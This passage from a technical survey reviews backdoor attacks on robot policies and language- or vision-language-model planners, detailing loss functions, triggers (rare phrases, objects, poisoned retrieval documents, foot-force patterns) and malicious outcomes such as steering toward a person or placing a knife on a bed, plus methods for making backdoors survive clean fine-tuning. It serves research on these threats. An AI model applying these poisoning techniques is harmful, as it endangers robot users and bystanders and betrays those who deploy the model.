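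In the ablations, the policy trained without the ordinary loss completed no tasks, with or without the trigger. Removing the backdoor loss reduced the ASR to zero on every suite. Removing the magnitude term hardly changed the ASR (from 64.4% to 66.7% on LIBERO-10), so its purpose is to disguise the attack. The ablation lists an ASR of 100% for the full attack on LIBERO-Spatial, but the main results give 91.1% for what appears to be the same model. The zero ASR on LIBERO-10 without the backdoor loss is also hard to reconcile with the stated definition of ASR, because that policy failed 15.6% of clean tasks.

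An and colleagues also trained backdoors for ten tasks on a physical Franka arm, in a desk scene and a kitchen scene. In one task, the trigger was a white bag in the background, which made the hand drift and miss an ink bottle. In another, a lid on a cup made the gripper close just short of a bowl's rim. They report that the triggered robot failed consistently but give no success rates, so the trials show that the attack can work on hardware but not how often.

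### Does integration amplify an early error?

An and colleagues attribute the attack's strength to how a flow-matching policy integrates velocities. They argue that the solver naturally amplifies a small early error over the rest of the path, so the velocity field can stay largely normal after $\tau_0$. A one-dimensional example shows that integration alone does not necessarily amplify the error.

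If a scene has only one correct action $A$, the noise can be worked out from the current position $A^\tau$, and the ideal velocity becomes

$$A - \varepsilon = \frac{A - A^{\tau}}{1-\tau}$$

The velocity is the distance left to the target divided by the time left. Suppose the action is a single number that starts at 0, the malicious target is 1 and the benign target is 0. During the first half of generation, the field points to the malicious target, so the velocity stays at 1 and the action reaches 0.5. The field then switches to the benign target. The remaining distance is −0.5 and the remaining time is 0.5, so the velocity is −1 and the action returns to 0.

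The early error has disappeared, and it would disappear even if the switch came much later. π0 takes ten steps of 0.1. In the last step, the ideal field sets the velocity to the remaining distance divided by 0.1, and π0 moves at that velocity for 0.1, so it lands on the benign target from any position. For *FlowHijack* to work, the trained field must differ from this ideal one in some way.

The training objective makes it likely that the field stays altered after $\tau_0$. Triggered scenes appear only in the backdoor loss and the magnitude term, and after $\tau_0$ neither term sets the field's direction when the trigger is present. A network trained to aim the field at $A^*$ at a flow time of 0.4 will probably still aim it near $A^*$ at 0.5. In the example, a field that keeps pointing to the malicious target takes the action all the way to 1. An and colleagues could test this by measuring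 the field's direction in triggered scenes after $\tau_0$.

An early push could also move the action towards a different solution. Suppose a robot arm can pass an obstacle equally well on the left (−1) or the right (+1). The ideal field then averages the directions towards these two actions, weighted by how likely each is from the current position. Any path below 0 ends at −1 and any path above 0 ends at +1, so a small push across 0 changes the result by 2. The field amplifies the push, but the clean demonstrations also support the resulting action, so the arm may still complete its task.

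*DRIFT* (Tae and Lee, 2026) tested how errors spread in an unmodified π0 by showing the policy an adversarial patch during one of its ten steps and the normal image during the others. An early error first shrank and then grew about threefold, although the later steps used the clean image. In the two-target example, the gap between two paths close to 0 likewise narrows until $\tau$ is about 0.38 and then widens. Real policies may therefore amplify some early errors. However, *DRIFT* tracked differences in velocity, which can stay large while the action itself recovers. In the one-target example, the velocity differs from the benign one by 1 until the end, even as the action returns to 0.

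The ablation of the injection window does not support strong amplification either. An and colleagues ran it on LIBERO-Goal with the offset attack:

| End of the window, $\tau_0$ | Clean success | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95.4% | 23.9% |
| 0.2 | 95.3% | 57.4% |
| 0.4 | 97.8% | 100% |
| 0.6 | 97.5% | 100% |
| 0.8 | 96.6% | 100% |

A window of 0.1 was not enough, which suggests that the solver does not strongly amplify every early error. An and colleagues suggest that a narrow window gives the network too little signal to learn the malicious field. That may be part of the reason, but the loss draws every flow time from inside the window, so narrowing it concentrates the malicious examples without reducing their number. The results would also make sense if the attack depends on the field staying altered. After a window of 0.1, generation still has nine tenths of its course in which to recover.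 A wider window leaves less time, so the altered direction is more likely to persist.

Offsets can also accumulate from one action to the next, independently of flow time. *SilentDrift* (2026) describes how small errors add up when actions are displacements and the robot carries out a whole chunk before taking a new observation. An offset of 1 mm per action adds up to 5 cm over a chunk of 50 actions. The arm can therefore miss its target by a wide margin even if the policy generates every offset exactly as trained, without amplification.

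### TrapVLA: choosing how the robot fails

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *TrapVLA*, trained policies to fail in four specific ways:

- The gripper closes before it reaches the object.
- The hand tries to grasp at a set distance from the object.
- The gripper opens before the object reaches its destination.
- The hand releases the object at a set distance from the destination.

One model contains all four failures, each of which could be mistaken for an accident. Each failure has its own text trigger, an ordinary-sounding phrase at the start of the instruction, such as "Based on the task description".

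Plain joint training has trouble with such failures because the trigger is present for the whole task but the robot's behaviour changes only briefly. In one demonstration, only 23 consecutive actions differed from the normal ones. If that demonstration had 230 actions, a policy that ignored the trigger phrase would still be right on about 90% of the triggered examples, so the backdoor loss would be low even though the backdoor did not work.

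Liu and colleagues address this by pairing each triggered example $(x', a^*)$ with the clean example $(x, a)$ from the same moment of the same task. The policy's response to the trigger is the change in its output, $\Delta\hat{a} = f_\theta(x') - f_\theta(x)$, and the change the attacker wants is $\Delta a = a^* - a$. Let $S$ be the pairs from the short interval in which the robot should deviate, and $S^c$ all the others. The added term is

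$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{res}} = \mathbb{E}_{S}\,\|\Delta a - \Delta\hat{a}\|_1 + \mathbb{E}_{S^c}\,\max\big(0,\ \|\Delta\hat{a}\|_1 - \kappa\big)$$

The average over $S$ trains the policy to make the desired change during the interval. The average over $S^c$ penalises any response to the trigger larger than a small tolerance $\kappa$ outside the interval. The attacker adds $\mathcal{L}_{\text{res}}$, multiplied by a weight, to the joint objective.

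$\mathcal{L}_{\text{res}}$ gives the short interval more weight in training. It averages over $S$ separately, so the ordinary actions do not dilute the 23 unusual ones, however long the demonstration is. The term adds no new behaviour to learn, because a policy that fitted both parts of the joint objective perfectly would already make it zero.

Liu and colleagues also used a stricter measure of success, configured ASR, which counts a trial as a success only if the hand is close to the position the attacker specified when the gripper first closes or opens. The measure doesn't cover what happens afterwards, so a trial in which the robot recovered and finished its task could still count as a successful attack. The table gives averages over the four LIBERO suites.

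| Configured failure | OpenVLA-OFT: joint objective only | OpenVLA-OFT: with added term | π0.5: joint objective only | π0.5: with added term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closes early | 6.0% | 94.3% | 95.2% | 96.8% |
| Grasps off target | 82.0% | 96.7% | 93.3% | 91.6% |
| Opens early | 0.6% | 98.0% | 97.7% | 96.7% |
| Releases off target | 84.2% | 95.0% | 91.6% | 93.2% |

On OpenVLA-OFT, the two timing failures almost never occurred without the added term and almost always occurred with it. These failures depend on the gripper opening or closing a moment too soon, and such moments make up a very small part of the training data. Adding more backdoor data did not reliably make plain joint training work. In a separate test of early closing on LIBERO-Object, its configured ASR was 82.4% when 30% of the data carried the backdoor, 10.2% at 50% and 93.2% at 90%. These jumps suggest that plain training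 is unstable. Since Liu and colleagues list only one random seed, some of the near-zero results in the table may be partly due to chance.

The added term made little difference on π0.5, a flow-matching policy, so an attacker can choose how π0.5 fails without any special treatment of the velocity field. Liu and colleagues suggest that this is because π0.5 has a separate action expert, which can learn distinct flows for clean and triggered instructions.

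The results also weaken An and colleagues' argument that a text trigger would probably have little effect. They had found that an unmodified π0 ignored extra words in an instruction and could put a bowl on a plate even when the word "bowl" was missing. But malicious training teaches a model to respond to a particular phrase, and the model they tested had no such training.

Liu and colleagues then ran π0.5 on a physical six-joint arm, with 30 trials of each failure on each of two tasks, one involving a toy eggplant and the other a cup. The configured ASR was between 93.3% and 100%. Clean success on the two tasks was 93.3% and 100%, compared with 96.7% and 100% for an unmodified model. The ASR was far higher than the 57.5% that Huang and colleagues reached with a complete task of the attacker's choosing. The two studies used different arms and tasks, but the *TrapVLA* failures also require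 much less of the robot, which performs a familiar task normally and deviates only around one gripper movement.

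## How are the language and vision-language models that plan for robots backdoored?

Some targeted attacks are easier on planners than on VLA policies because a planner leaves the movement to other software. To send an arm to the wrong object, the attacker may only need to change one word in the plan, and the robot's own grasping software will then pick up that object. It is harder to limit the attack to when the trigger is present, because planners generalise readily and one that has learned a malicious plan tends to use it without the trigger too.

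### From a bad plan to a physical action

*StepTrigger* shows how a robot can carry out a malicious plan even when its controller has not been tampered with. The robot is a simulated four-legged Unitree Go1, and its planner is a fine-tuned vision-language model. The planner receives a map, a set of possible waypoints, a list of recognised objects and force readings from the feet, and it returns a target point. Other software, which the attacker does not modify, checks the target, plans a path and sends motion commands.

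The trigger is a patch of small stones or low spikes, which produces an unusual pattern of forces as the robot walks over it. The planner then chooses waypoints that lead towards a blue cylinder, which stands for a person. A point near a person can be as reachable as any other, so checking whether the robot can reach a waypoint may not stop the attack.

In their survey of robots controlled by language models, Huang and colleagues point out that whether a command is safe depends on the situation. "Move forward" is harmless in open space but dangerous near a cliff edge or a person. A filter that examines only the command's text will miss the difference.

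On recorded test inputs, the *StepTrigger* planner chose the attacker's target in 76.25% of triggered cases. It behaved normally in 98.75% of ordinary cases and in 92.5% of cases where something other than the trigger, such as a bump against a wall, had disturbed the force readings. These figures describe single decisions, not completed walks. *Silent Sabotage* (2026) also uses a robot's internal state as the trigger.

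A malicious plan must also reach the controller in a form that the software can execute. Xie and Wei-Kocsis (2026) tested this in *From Prompt to Physical Action* on robots that run ROS 2, a widely used framework for connecting robot software. A language model turns a typed instruction into a JSON text command with named fields for forward speed, turning speed and duration. A control program reads these fields and passes the command to the robot.

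Xie and Wei-Kocsis put the backdoor in LoRA adapters for four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The trigger was the phrase "robot car", and the malicious action was a left turn, whatever the user had asked for. They compared two kinds of poisoned training data:

- **Plain-language steps.** The model learned to write "Turn left" when the trigger was present. The system then prompted it again for the JSON command, and this command generally followed the user's real instruction, so the robot did as it was told.
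- **JSON commands.** The model learned to write the malicious command itself. The robot turned left in about 83% of triggered trials, averaged across the models, and followed more than 93% of clean instructions correctly.

The tests used a simple simulator and a small wheeled robot. The paper concludes that a backdoor has to match the format of the executable command. This may be specific to systems like the one tested, in which the model apparently still had the user's instruction when it wrote the command. If the software worked out the command from the plan alone, a poisoned plan would probably be enough. The paper also doesn't report how often the plain-language version failed.

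### BALD: words, scenes and retrieved documents

Jiao, Xie and colleagues (2024) gave an early account of the threat to planners in *Can We Trust Embodied Agents?* and called their set of attacks BALD. Their attacker fine-tunes a language model for driving or household tasks, publishes it on a hub such as Hugging Face and relies on its good performance to attract users. Users have a reason to want a fine-tuned model, since clean fine-tuning raised GPT-3.5's rate of correct decisions from 68.8% to 100% in HighwayEnv, a motorway simulator.

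Jiao and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA2 with a LoRA adapter. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 through their makers' fine-tuning services, where users cannot see which parameters change.

The simplest BALD attack, which uses a rare phrase as the trigger, caused the malicious decision in 100% of triggered trials for all three models, both in the motorway simulator and on nuScenes, a dataset of real driving scenes. For GPT-3.5 and LLaMA2, poisoning 7.5% of the training examples was enough for a success rate near 100%. However, someone has to insert the phrase into the planner's prompt while the vehicle or robot is running, which requires access to its internal systems.

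A scene trigger avoids this requirement because the backdoor responds to a situation, such as a grey trash bin ahead of the car, which an attacker can set up physically or wait for. These planners receive text descriptions of their surroundings, so the trigger is the meaning of a description rather than a fixed phrase.

The planner had trouble distinguishing such a trigger from similar scenes. In a basic version of the attack on GPT-3.5, it made the malicious decision in 94% of triggered scenes, but also in 96% of "boundary" scenes, which resembled the trigger scene without matching it. Adding boundary scenes with safe answers to the training data reduced these false activations but also cut the attack success rate to 18%.

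Jiao and colleagues solved this by giving the two kinds of example different reasoning. The reasoning in the malicious examples refers to an invented rule, the "law of gray-trash-bin-in-front". This probably helps because the model has to state whether the rule applies before it chooses an action. With this change, the attack success rate was 78% and the false activation rate was 12%.

| Model | HighwayEnv: ASR / false activations | nuScenes: ASR / false activations |
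|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 95.1% / 13.1% | 78% / 12% |
| LLaMA2 | 74.2% / 22.6% | 86% / 16% |
| PaLM2 | 100% / 42% | 36% / 2% |

PaLM2 has both the highest and the lowest ASR, and it has more false activations in the test where its ASR is higher. It seems to have learned the trigger too broadly in that test and too narrowly in the other, so the ASR alone would be misleading. Neither result fits the paper's summary, which says scene attacks succeed more than 65% of the time and up to 90%.

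The last BALD attack targets planners that use retrieval. Such a planner searches a database for past experience similar to the current scene and adds the best match to its prompt. The attacker needs a backdoored model that responds to a trigger word and must insert a few documents into the database. Each document accurately describes a particular scene and contains the trigger word. When the robot encounters that scene, the search retrieves the document, which puts the trigger word in the planner's prompt. The documents alone would have little effect because a clean model mostly ignores the word.

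This attack depends heavily on retrieval. In HighwayEnv, Jiao and colleagues chose an unusual scene, a red Mazda CX-5 with its hazard lights on, and the attack succeeded in 95% to 100% of trials. On nuScenes they used the grey trash bin, and success fell to 35.5%, although every retrieved document led to the malicious decision. The figure was the same for all three models, which makes sense if retrieval was the bottleneck.

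Jiao and colleagues also tested their attacks on a household planner in VirtualHome, a home simulator. The attacker's goal was to make the robot put a knife on a bed. The word and retrieval attacks succeeded in every trial, and the scene attack succeeded in 85%. In one demonstration, a user asked the robot to wash the dishes, but the kitchen served as the trigger and the robot put a knife on the bed.

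### BEAT: changing goals at the sight of an object

The planners in BALD read descriptions of a scene, whereas *BEAT* (Zhan, Ha and colleagues, 2025) attacks planners that receive camera images directly. An object is harder to learn as a trigger than a phrase because it can look very different from different viewpoints.

At each step $t$, the planner receives the user's instruction $q$, a text history $h_t$ of its earlier actions and their results, and the current image $v_t$. It then chooses an action $a_t$, such as picking up an object. If $\hat{t}$ is the first step at which the trigger object is visible, the attacker wants the planner $\tilde{\pi}$ to behave as follows:

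$$
\tilde{\pi}(a_t \mid q,h_t,v_t)=
\begin{cases}
\pi^{\text{benign}}(a_t \mid q,h_t,v_t), & t<\hat{t}\\
\pi^{\text{attack}}(a_t \mid q,h_t,v_t), & t\ge\hat{t}
\end{cases}
$$

The planner works on the user's task until the trigger object appears in its view, then pursues the attacker's goal for the rest of the run. It has to continue even if the object leaves its view, although the only image it receives is the current one. It can probably do this because the text history shows that it has already begun the malicious plan.

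Zhan and colleagues used two household simulators. In VAB-OmniGibson, the trigger was a kitchen knife and the malicious goal was to put it on the sofa. In EB-ALFRED, the trigger was a vase and the goal was to drop it on the floor. The planner chose actions from a fixed list, and the simulator carried them out. Successful malicious plans took nine steps on average.

The attack needs three sets of training data:

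- **Benign runs.** Several vision-language models carried out ordinary tasks in scenes without the trigger object. Zhan and colleagues kept only the successful runs.
- **Malicious runs.** A model began an ordinary task, and a scripted controller took over as soon as the object came into view. The training data includes only the steps from that point on.
- **Paired examples.** Zhan and colleagues took the moment when the object first appeared, removed the object from the scene and replayed the same earlier actions. This gave them two images with the same instruction and history, one with the object and one without it. The planner should start the malicious plan in the first case and continue the user's task in the second.

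Training has two stages. The first is supervised fine-tuning on the benign and malicious runs, which raises the probability of the recorded action at each step. Its objective is essentially the joint objective used to backdoor VLA policies.

After this stage the planner can carry out both kinds of task, but it often chooses the wrong one. A planner built on InternVL3 activated the backdoor in 81.3% of EB-ALFRED runs that contained no vase. This may be partly because the malicious runs for EB-ALFRED came from only 12 scenes and the benign runs from 41, so the model could have learned to associate the attack with certain rooms, or with some other detail, instead of the vase.

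### Contrastive trigger learning

The second stage, contrastive trigger learning, uses the paired examples to teach the planner when to switch. Zhan and colleagues keep a frozen copy of the planner from the first stage, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and continue training the planner itself, $\pi_\theta$. For each image, $a^w$ is the action the attacker prefers and $a^l$ is the action the attacker wants the planner to reject. If $\pi(a)$ is the probability that a planner gives to action $a$ in the current situation, the change since the first stage is

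$$r(a)=\log\pi_\theta(a)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)$$

This is positive for an action that has become more likely and negative for one that has become less likely. The loss for one example is

$$\mathcal{L}=\log\Big(1+e^{-\beta\,[r(a^w)-r(a^l)]}\Big)-\frac{\alpha}{|a^w|}\log\pi_\theta(a^w)$$

The first part, the preference term, shrinks as the preferred action becomes more likely relative to the rejected one, and $\beta$ sets how much a given difference counts. With a small $\beta$, the planner has to move further from the frozen copy before the term levels off.

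Suppose the image contains the vase, and the frozen copy gives the malicious action a probability of 0.3 and the ordinary action 0.6. At the start of this stage, $r$ is 0 for both actions, so the preference term is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. If training changes the probabilities to 0.8 and 0.1, $r$ becomes 0.98 for the malicious action and −1.79 for the ordinary one. With $\beta = 0.5$, the term falls to 0.22.

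The preference term has a weakness, because it depends only on the relative change in the two actions' probabilities. It would also be 0.22 if the probability of the malicious action fell from 0.3 to 0.15 while that of the ordinary action fell from 0.6 to 0.019. The planner would then usually take neither action.

The last term in the loss prevents this by penalising the planner whenever the preferred action becomes unlikely. It is the ordinary supervised loss on that action, divided by the action's number of tokens, $|a^w|$, and multiplied by a weight $\alpha$. Zhan and colleagues also mix in examples from the first stage, using the same action as both $a^w$ and $a^l$. The two values of $r$ then cancel, so these examples affect only the last term and help the planner retain its general skills.

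For the matching image without the vase, the two actions swap roles. The instruction and history are identical, so the planner can do well on both examples only by responding to the difference between the images. The paired examples in *TrapVLA* serve much the same purpose for VLA policies.

### How well the switch works

Zhan and colleagues tested each planner in each simulator on 100 scenarios with the trigger and 100 without. ASR here is the share of triggered scenarios that ended with the attacker's goal achieved. A false activation is a run without the trigger in which the planner's written reasoning refers to the backdoor. Activation F1 combines the share of the planner's switches that were correct with the share of the trigger's first appearances that led to a switch. The arrows show the change from the first stage alone to both stages.

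| Planner and simulator | Clean success | ASR | False activations | Activation F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL 7B, VAB-OmniGibson | 10% → 18% | 47.6% → 77.9% | 7.0% → 0% | 0.713 → 0.923 |
| Qwen2-VL 7B, EB-ALFRED | 17% → 34% | 40.2% → 59.2% | 22.5% → 0% | 0.667 → 0.721 |
| InternVL3 8B, VAB-OmniGibson | 11% → 23% | 46.5% → 74.1% | 50.0% → 0% | 0.562 → 0.951 |
| InternVL3 8B, EB-ALFRED | 16% → 26% | 69.0% → 80.8% | 81.3% → 0% | 0.655 → 0.872 |
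| GPT-4o, VAB-OmniGibson | 23% | 32.4% | 10.0% | 0.517 |
| GPT-4o, EB-ALFRED | 14% | 55.8% | 19.5% | 0.663 |

For Qwen2-VL and InternVL3, the attack trains LoRA adapters in the language part and leaves the vision part unchanged. The backdoor must therefore rely on visual features the model already had, whereas *BadVLA* creates new ones. GPT-4o has only one set of results because OpenAI's fine-tuning service did not support preference training with images.

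The second stage improved every measure. Activation F1 rose most for InternVL3 in VAB-OmniGibson, by 39 points. Clean success rose mainly because the planner no longer abandoned ordinary tasks after false activations.

All of these planners were much better at the attacker's task than at the user's tasks. Even after both stages, they completed only 18% to 34% of the user's tasks. The comparison is uneven because the attacker's goal was always the same in each simulator, while the user's tasks varied. The simulator also handled the physical details of grasping, which often make targeted attacks on VLA policies fail.

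The F1 scores help explain the failed attacks. If every switch was correct, Qwen2-VL's score of 0.721 in EB-ALFRED means it switched at only about 56% of the vase's first appearances. Zhan and colleagues attribute most failures there to missed triggers, partly because the vase could be small or obscured. In VAB-OmniGibson, the images include boxes around the objects, which makes the knife easier to find. By the same calculation, InternVL3 switched at about 91% of the knife's first appearances, but it achieved the malicious goal in only 74.1% of scenarios. Some of its attacks failed later, while the robot was navigating or trying to grasp the knife.

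Both stages are necessary. When Zhan and colleagues used only contrastive training on Qwen2-VL in VAB-OmniGibson, the planner nearly always switched when it should (activation F1 was above 0.98), but it carried out both kinds of task worse. The ASR was at most 67.6%, and clean success fell to 3% or 4%.

The backdoor also activated 92.3% of the time when knives appeared in unlikely places that were absent from the training data, such as bathrooms, gardens and supermarkets. It still worked with a reworded system prompt, although the attack success rate fell from 77.9% to 65.9%.

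In EB-ALFRED, vases of different shapes activated the backdoor, as did partly visible ones. This flexibility could expose the attack, because an owner would probably notice a robot that kept carrying knives to the sofa. The 0% false activation rate was measured in scenes with no trigger object, so it doesn't show how the planner would behave in a real kitchen, where knives are common. A rarer object would be a better trigger, but the attacker would then need to know whether similar objects also activate the backdoor.

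### BadVLMDriver: malicious advice to a car

Ni, Ye and colleagues (2024) had already encountered false activations in driving, in *Physical Backdoor Attack can Jeopardize Driving with Vision-Large-Language Models*. Their attack, BadVLMDriver, targets a model that recommends driving actions from images of the road, which conventional software then turns into control signals. The trigger is an everyday object, such as a football or a balloon, that makes the model recommend sudden braking or acceleration.

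Ni and colleagues used image-editing software to add the trigger to photographs from nuScenes. They paired each edited image with a "replay", the original photograph and the clean model's answer to it. They then trained on a version of the joint objective, using the replays as the clean set.

Training changed LLaVA-1.5's language model and the connector that passes visual information to it, but not the vision encoder. In MiniGPT-4, the other target model, both the vision encoder and the language model stayed frozen.

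Across five trigger objects and two kinds of malicious advice, the attack success rate on edited images was 58% to 90% for LLaVA-1.5 and 57% to 79% for MiniGPT-4. Ni and colleagues suggest that LLaVA-1.5 learned the backdoor better on average because its language model could change during fine-tuning. The false activation rate stayed below 4% in every test.

This result depended on both the replays and varied wording. Without the replays, LLaVA-1.5 gave the malicious advice for 96% to 100% of ordinary images. Even with them, the false activation rate was 35% to 83% when every malicious example used the same sentence.

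Ni and colleagues also collected 100 real photographs of people with balloons, and LLaVA-1.5 recommended sudden acceleration in response to 92% of them. The tests measured only the model's written advice and did not involve a moving car. A vehicle's other software might reject the advice, for example because its sensors detect a person ahead. *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving* (2026) extends this line of work with a trigger that combines graffiti and cross-lingual text.

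### Attacks that leave the main model unchanged

Many robots send their requests to a large language model on a central server, where an attacker may be unable to change the model's weights. *MuTRAP* (Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues, 2025) instead puts the backdoor in a soft prompt, a short series of learned vectors that the system adds to each request to adapt the model to a particular job. Each robot can have its own soft prompt, while the main model stays frozen. An earlier version of the paper called the attack Robo-Troj.

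The attacker trains only the small network that produces the soft prompt, again with a joint objective. A trigger word in the request then makes the clean language model write the attacker's plan. Across seven models, the ASR was 97% to 100%, where success means the plan contained every malicious step. Without a trigger, the planners avoided harmful plans at least 99.4% of the time.

Al Nahian and colleagues wanted one soft prompt to respond to many triggers, so that an attacker could switch between them. When they chose ten trigger words by hand, almost any extra word seemed to act as a trigger, and random words set off the backdoor up to 71.6% of the time. When they selected the words by optimisation before training the soft prompt, this rate fell to 2.5%, and even the least effective trigger worked 97.5% of the time.

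They also ran plans for six ordinary tasks in VirtualHome. Average success was slightly higher with the backdoor than without it for all five models they tested, but success on individual tasks sometimes changed greatly. Llama 2's success at watching television rose from 4.7% to 50.8%, while its success at working on a computer fell from 96.9% to 61.5%.

In a demonstration on a real robot arm, adding the trigger word "herical" to a request, as in "serve apple herical", produced a plan that ended with the robot cutting a toy hand. The demonstration shows that a robot can execute such a plan, but not how reliably. As with BALD's word trigger, someone has to include the unusual word in the request.

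*Robot Collapse* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) attacks a robot built from separate modules. One language model divides the user's instruction into steps, a vision-language model finds the objects, and a third module moves the arm. The attack, TrojanRobot, adds a malicious vision-language module between the planner and the object finder. Normally, this module passes on the names of the objects unchanged. When the trigger appears, it changes the list, for example by swapping two objects, and the other modules work normally but use the wrong names.

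The paper describes two versions of the attack. In one, Wang and colleagues planted a backdoor in the parameters of a small vision-language model by fine-tuning its language part, with a yellow CD as the trigger. The other version puts the malicious rule in the system prompt of a large commercial model and doesn't change any parameters.

TrojanRobot's highest success rates came from its prompt-based attack, so they are not evidence about poisoned checkpoints. On a physical UR3e arm, the fine-tuned module made the robot carry out the attacker's action in 17% of triggered trials on average, compared with 35% to 56% for three variants of the prompt-based attack. In simulation, the averages were 38% for the fine-tuned module and 86% to 90% for the prompt-based attacks.

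The fine-tuned module often failed to recognise its trigger. When Wang and colleagues tested it on its own with the camera at different angles, it gave the malicious output for about 42% of triggered images taken nearly face-on and for none taken at 60 to 75 degrees. Performance also dropped when the test images came from a different camera. They had trained the module on only 270 examples.

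## Does the backdoor survive when users fine-tune the checkpoint?

Clean fine-tuning changes a policy's parameters and may damage the backdoor, even though it never teaches the policy how to behave when the trigger appears. Two groups tested this with the *BadVLA* attack and reached opposite conclusions.

### Two conflicting results for BadVLA

*BadVLA* started with four backdoored OpenVLA policies, each trained on a different LIBERO suite. Each policy completed none of the tasks in the other three suites, even without a trigger. Fine-tuning on those suites raised success without the trigger to between 70% and 100%, and the backdoor still worked. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) after fine-tuning. The figures in brackets are for the suite where the policy was originally backdoored, and they are the same as before fine-tuning.

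| Original suite | LIBERO-10 | LIBERO-Goal | LIBERO-Object | LIBERO-Spatial | Reported average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-10 | (100%) | 71.2% | 100% | 91.3% | 90.6% |
| LIBERO-Goal | 86.0% | (96.6%) | 98.4% | 100% | 95.3% |
| LIBERO-Object | 98.2% | 94.9% | (98.4%) | 100% | 97.9% |
| LIBERO-Spatial | 82.4% | 96.6% | 100% | (100%) | 94.8% |

The reported averages include the bracketed figures. Without them, the averages are 87.5%, 94.8%, 97.7% and 93.0%, so the conclusion is much the same.

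The trigger does not seem to have weakened. In all twelve new tests, the ASR equals the value the formula gives when the policy completes no triggered tasks. The lowest ASR, 71.2%, comes from a policy that completed only 70% of tasks without the trigger, compared with 98.3% for an unmodified policy.

Zhou and colleagues planted the same attack in a base checkpoint and then fine-tuned the checkpoint on clean data. The attack success rate averaged only 31.7%, ranging from 22.9% on LIBERO-Goal to 41.8% on LIBERO-Spatial. With the trigger present, the policy still completed 62% of tasks on average, compared with 95% for an unmodified policy.

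The paper's conclusion that user fine-tuning easily erases such backdoors is a little too strong. The fine-tuned policy completed 87% of tasks without the trigger, and the trigger still lowered that rate by 25 percentage points. An attacker could not rely on this backdoor, but it would still put users at risk.

### What could explain the conflict?

The two groups used the same ASR formula and probably similar models. The unmodified policies in *BadVLA* completed 95% to 98% of tasks, which is close to the published results for OpenVLA-OFT and well above the 54% to 88% published for the original OpenVLA. The other conditions differed more.

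| | *BadVLA* | Zhou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | A policy trained on one LIBERO suite | A base model trained on the 90 short LIBERO tasks |
| User's data | The other three suites, one at a time | Four test suites, one at a time |
| Trigger | Probably a block of pixels | A blue mug |
| Modules the user trained | Not stated | Apparently all |

The starting checkpoint is an unlikely explanation. A policy that begins at 0% on a new suite has to change considerably to learn it, which should make the backdoor less likely to survive.

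The trigger may matter more. *BadVLA* does not name the trigger in this test, but the clean success rates match those of its pixel-block experiments, which suggests it was a pixel block. A fixed block looks the same in every image, while a mug's appearance changes with its position and the camera angle. But a simple trigger is not enough for a backdoor to survive fine-tuning. Zhou and colleagues also tested a BadNets-style backdoor triggered by a fixed image patch, and its ASR averaged only 7.8% after clean fine-tuning.

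The most plausible explanation is that the users in the two tests trained different modules. *BadVLA* freezes the backdoored perception module in its second stage. If the later fine-tuning also froze that module, the part of the model that separates triggered images from clean ones never changed.

The earlier two-feature example shows why this would matter. The policy computes an action $w z_1 + u z_2$, and the backdoor gives triggered scenes the features $(z_1, z_2) = (1, 4.7)$, while clean scenes have $(1, 0)$. With $w = 1$ and $u = -0.3$, the triggered action is about −0.4 instead of 1. Suppose the user's new task needs an action of 0.5. Fine-tuning on clean scenes lowers $w$ to 0.5 but cannot change $u$, because $z_2$ is zero in all of them. The triggered action becomes about −0.9, so the trigger still lowers the action by about 1.4, as it did before fine-tuning.

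If the user also trains the perception module, the result can differ. The parameters that produce $z_2$ for a triggered image also process ordinary images, so clean training can change them. If the trigger's feature happened to fall from 4.7 to 1, the triggered action would be 0.2, which is too small but in the right direction.

The two results would therefore be consistent if the perception module was frozen, but *BadVLA* does not say whether it was. Researchers could settle the question by fine-tuning one backdoored checkpoint twice, once with the perception module frozen and once with it trainable.

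### INFUSE: planting the backdoor where little changes

Zhou and colleagues built their own attack, INFUSE, by finding the modules that change least during ordinary fine-tuning and training the backdoor only into those.

The reasoning follows from what a single step of clean training does. If $g_c$ and $g_b$ are again the gradients of the clean loss and the backdoor loss, a small clean step of size $\eta$ changes the backdoor loss by approximately

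$$-\eta\, g_c \cdot g_b$$

A parameter contributes to this change only if clean training moves it and the backdoor depends on it. A backdoor should therefore last longer if it depends mainly on parameters that clean training hardly moves.

To find such parameters, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a clean OpenVLA-OFT model on several datasets and compared each module before and after. They used three measures of change. The first is the average absolute change in the module's parameters:

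$$D_i = \frac{1}{N_i}\sum_{p=1}^{N_i}\big|\theta^{(f)}_{i,p}-\theta^{(0)}_{i,p}\big|$$

Here $N_i$ is the number of parameters in module $i$, and $\theta^{(0)}$ and $\theta^{(f)}$ are their values before and after fine-tuning.

The second measure gives more weight to parameters that strongly affect the loss:

$$F_i = \frac{1}{N_i}\sum_{p=1}^{N_i}\big|\theta^{(f)}_{i,p}-\theta^{(0)}_{i,p}\big|\sqrt{F_p}$$

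Zhou and colleagues estimate $F_p$, the parameter's Fisher information, as the average squared gradient of the loss, so its square root is the typical size of the gradient. A parameter that moves by 0.01 with a typical gradient of 0.1 contributes 0.001 to the sum. One that moves by 0.001 with a typical gradient of 5 contributes 0.005, five times as much.

The third measure, activation shift, compares the module's outputs on the same inputs before and after fine-tuning:

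$$A_i = 1-\mathrm{CKA}\big(H^{(0)}_i,H^{(f)}_i\big)$$

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) is 1 when two sets of outputs, $H^{(0)}$ and $H^{(f)}$, have the same pattern of similarities between inputs. A low activation shift therefore means the module still represents scenes in much the same way, even if its parameters have changed.

The measures have very different scales, so Zhou and colleagues take their logarithms, rescale them from 0 to 1 and average them. They then select modules in order of stability until those selected account for a set share of the total Fisher-weighted change.

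The vision encoder, the projector and the language-model backbone were stable. Their parameters changed 100 to 1,000 times less than those of the two sensitive modules, the action head and a small network that feeds the robot's joint positions into the model.

The attack then freezes the sensitive modules and trains the stable ones with the joint objective, using demonstrations of malicious actions in scenes that contain a blue mug.

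Zhou and colleagues chose the stable modules partly by fine-tuning on the same four suites they later used to test the attack, although they assume the attacker doesn't have the user's data. This probably helped the attack only a little, because they were choosing among a few large modules and an attacker could measure the modules' stability on other data.

### Does the choice of modules matter?

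Zhou and colleagues compared three places to plant the backdoor. The table gives averages over the four LIBERO suites after clean fine-tuning.

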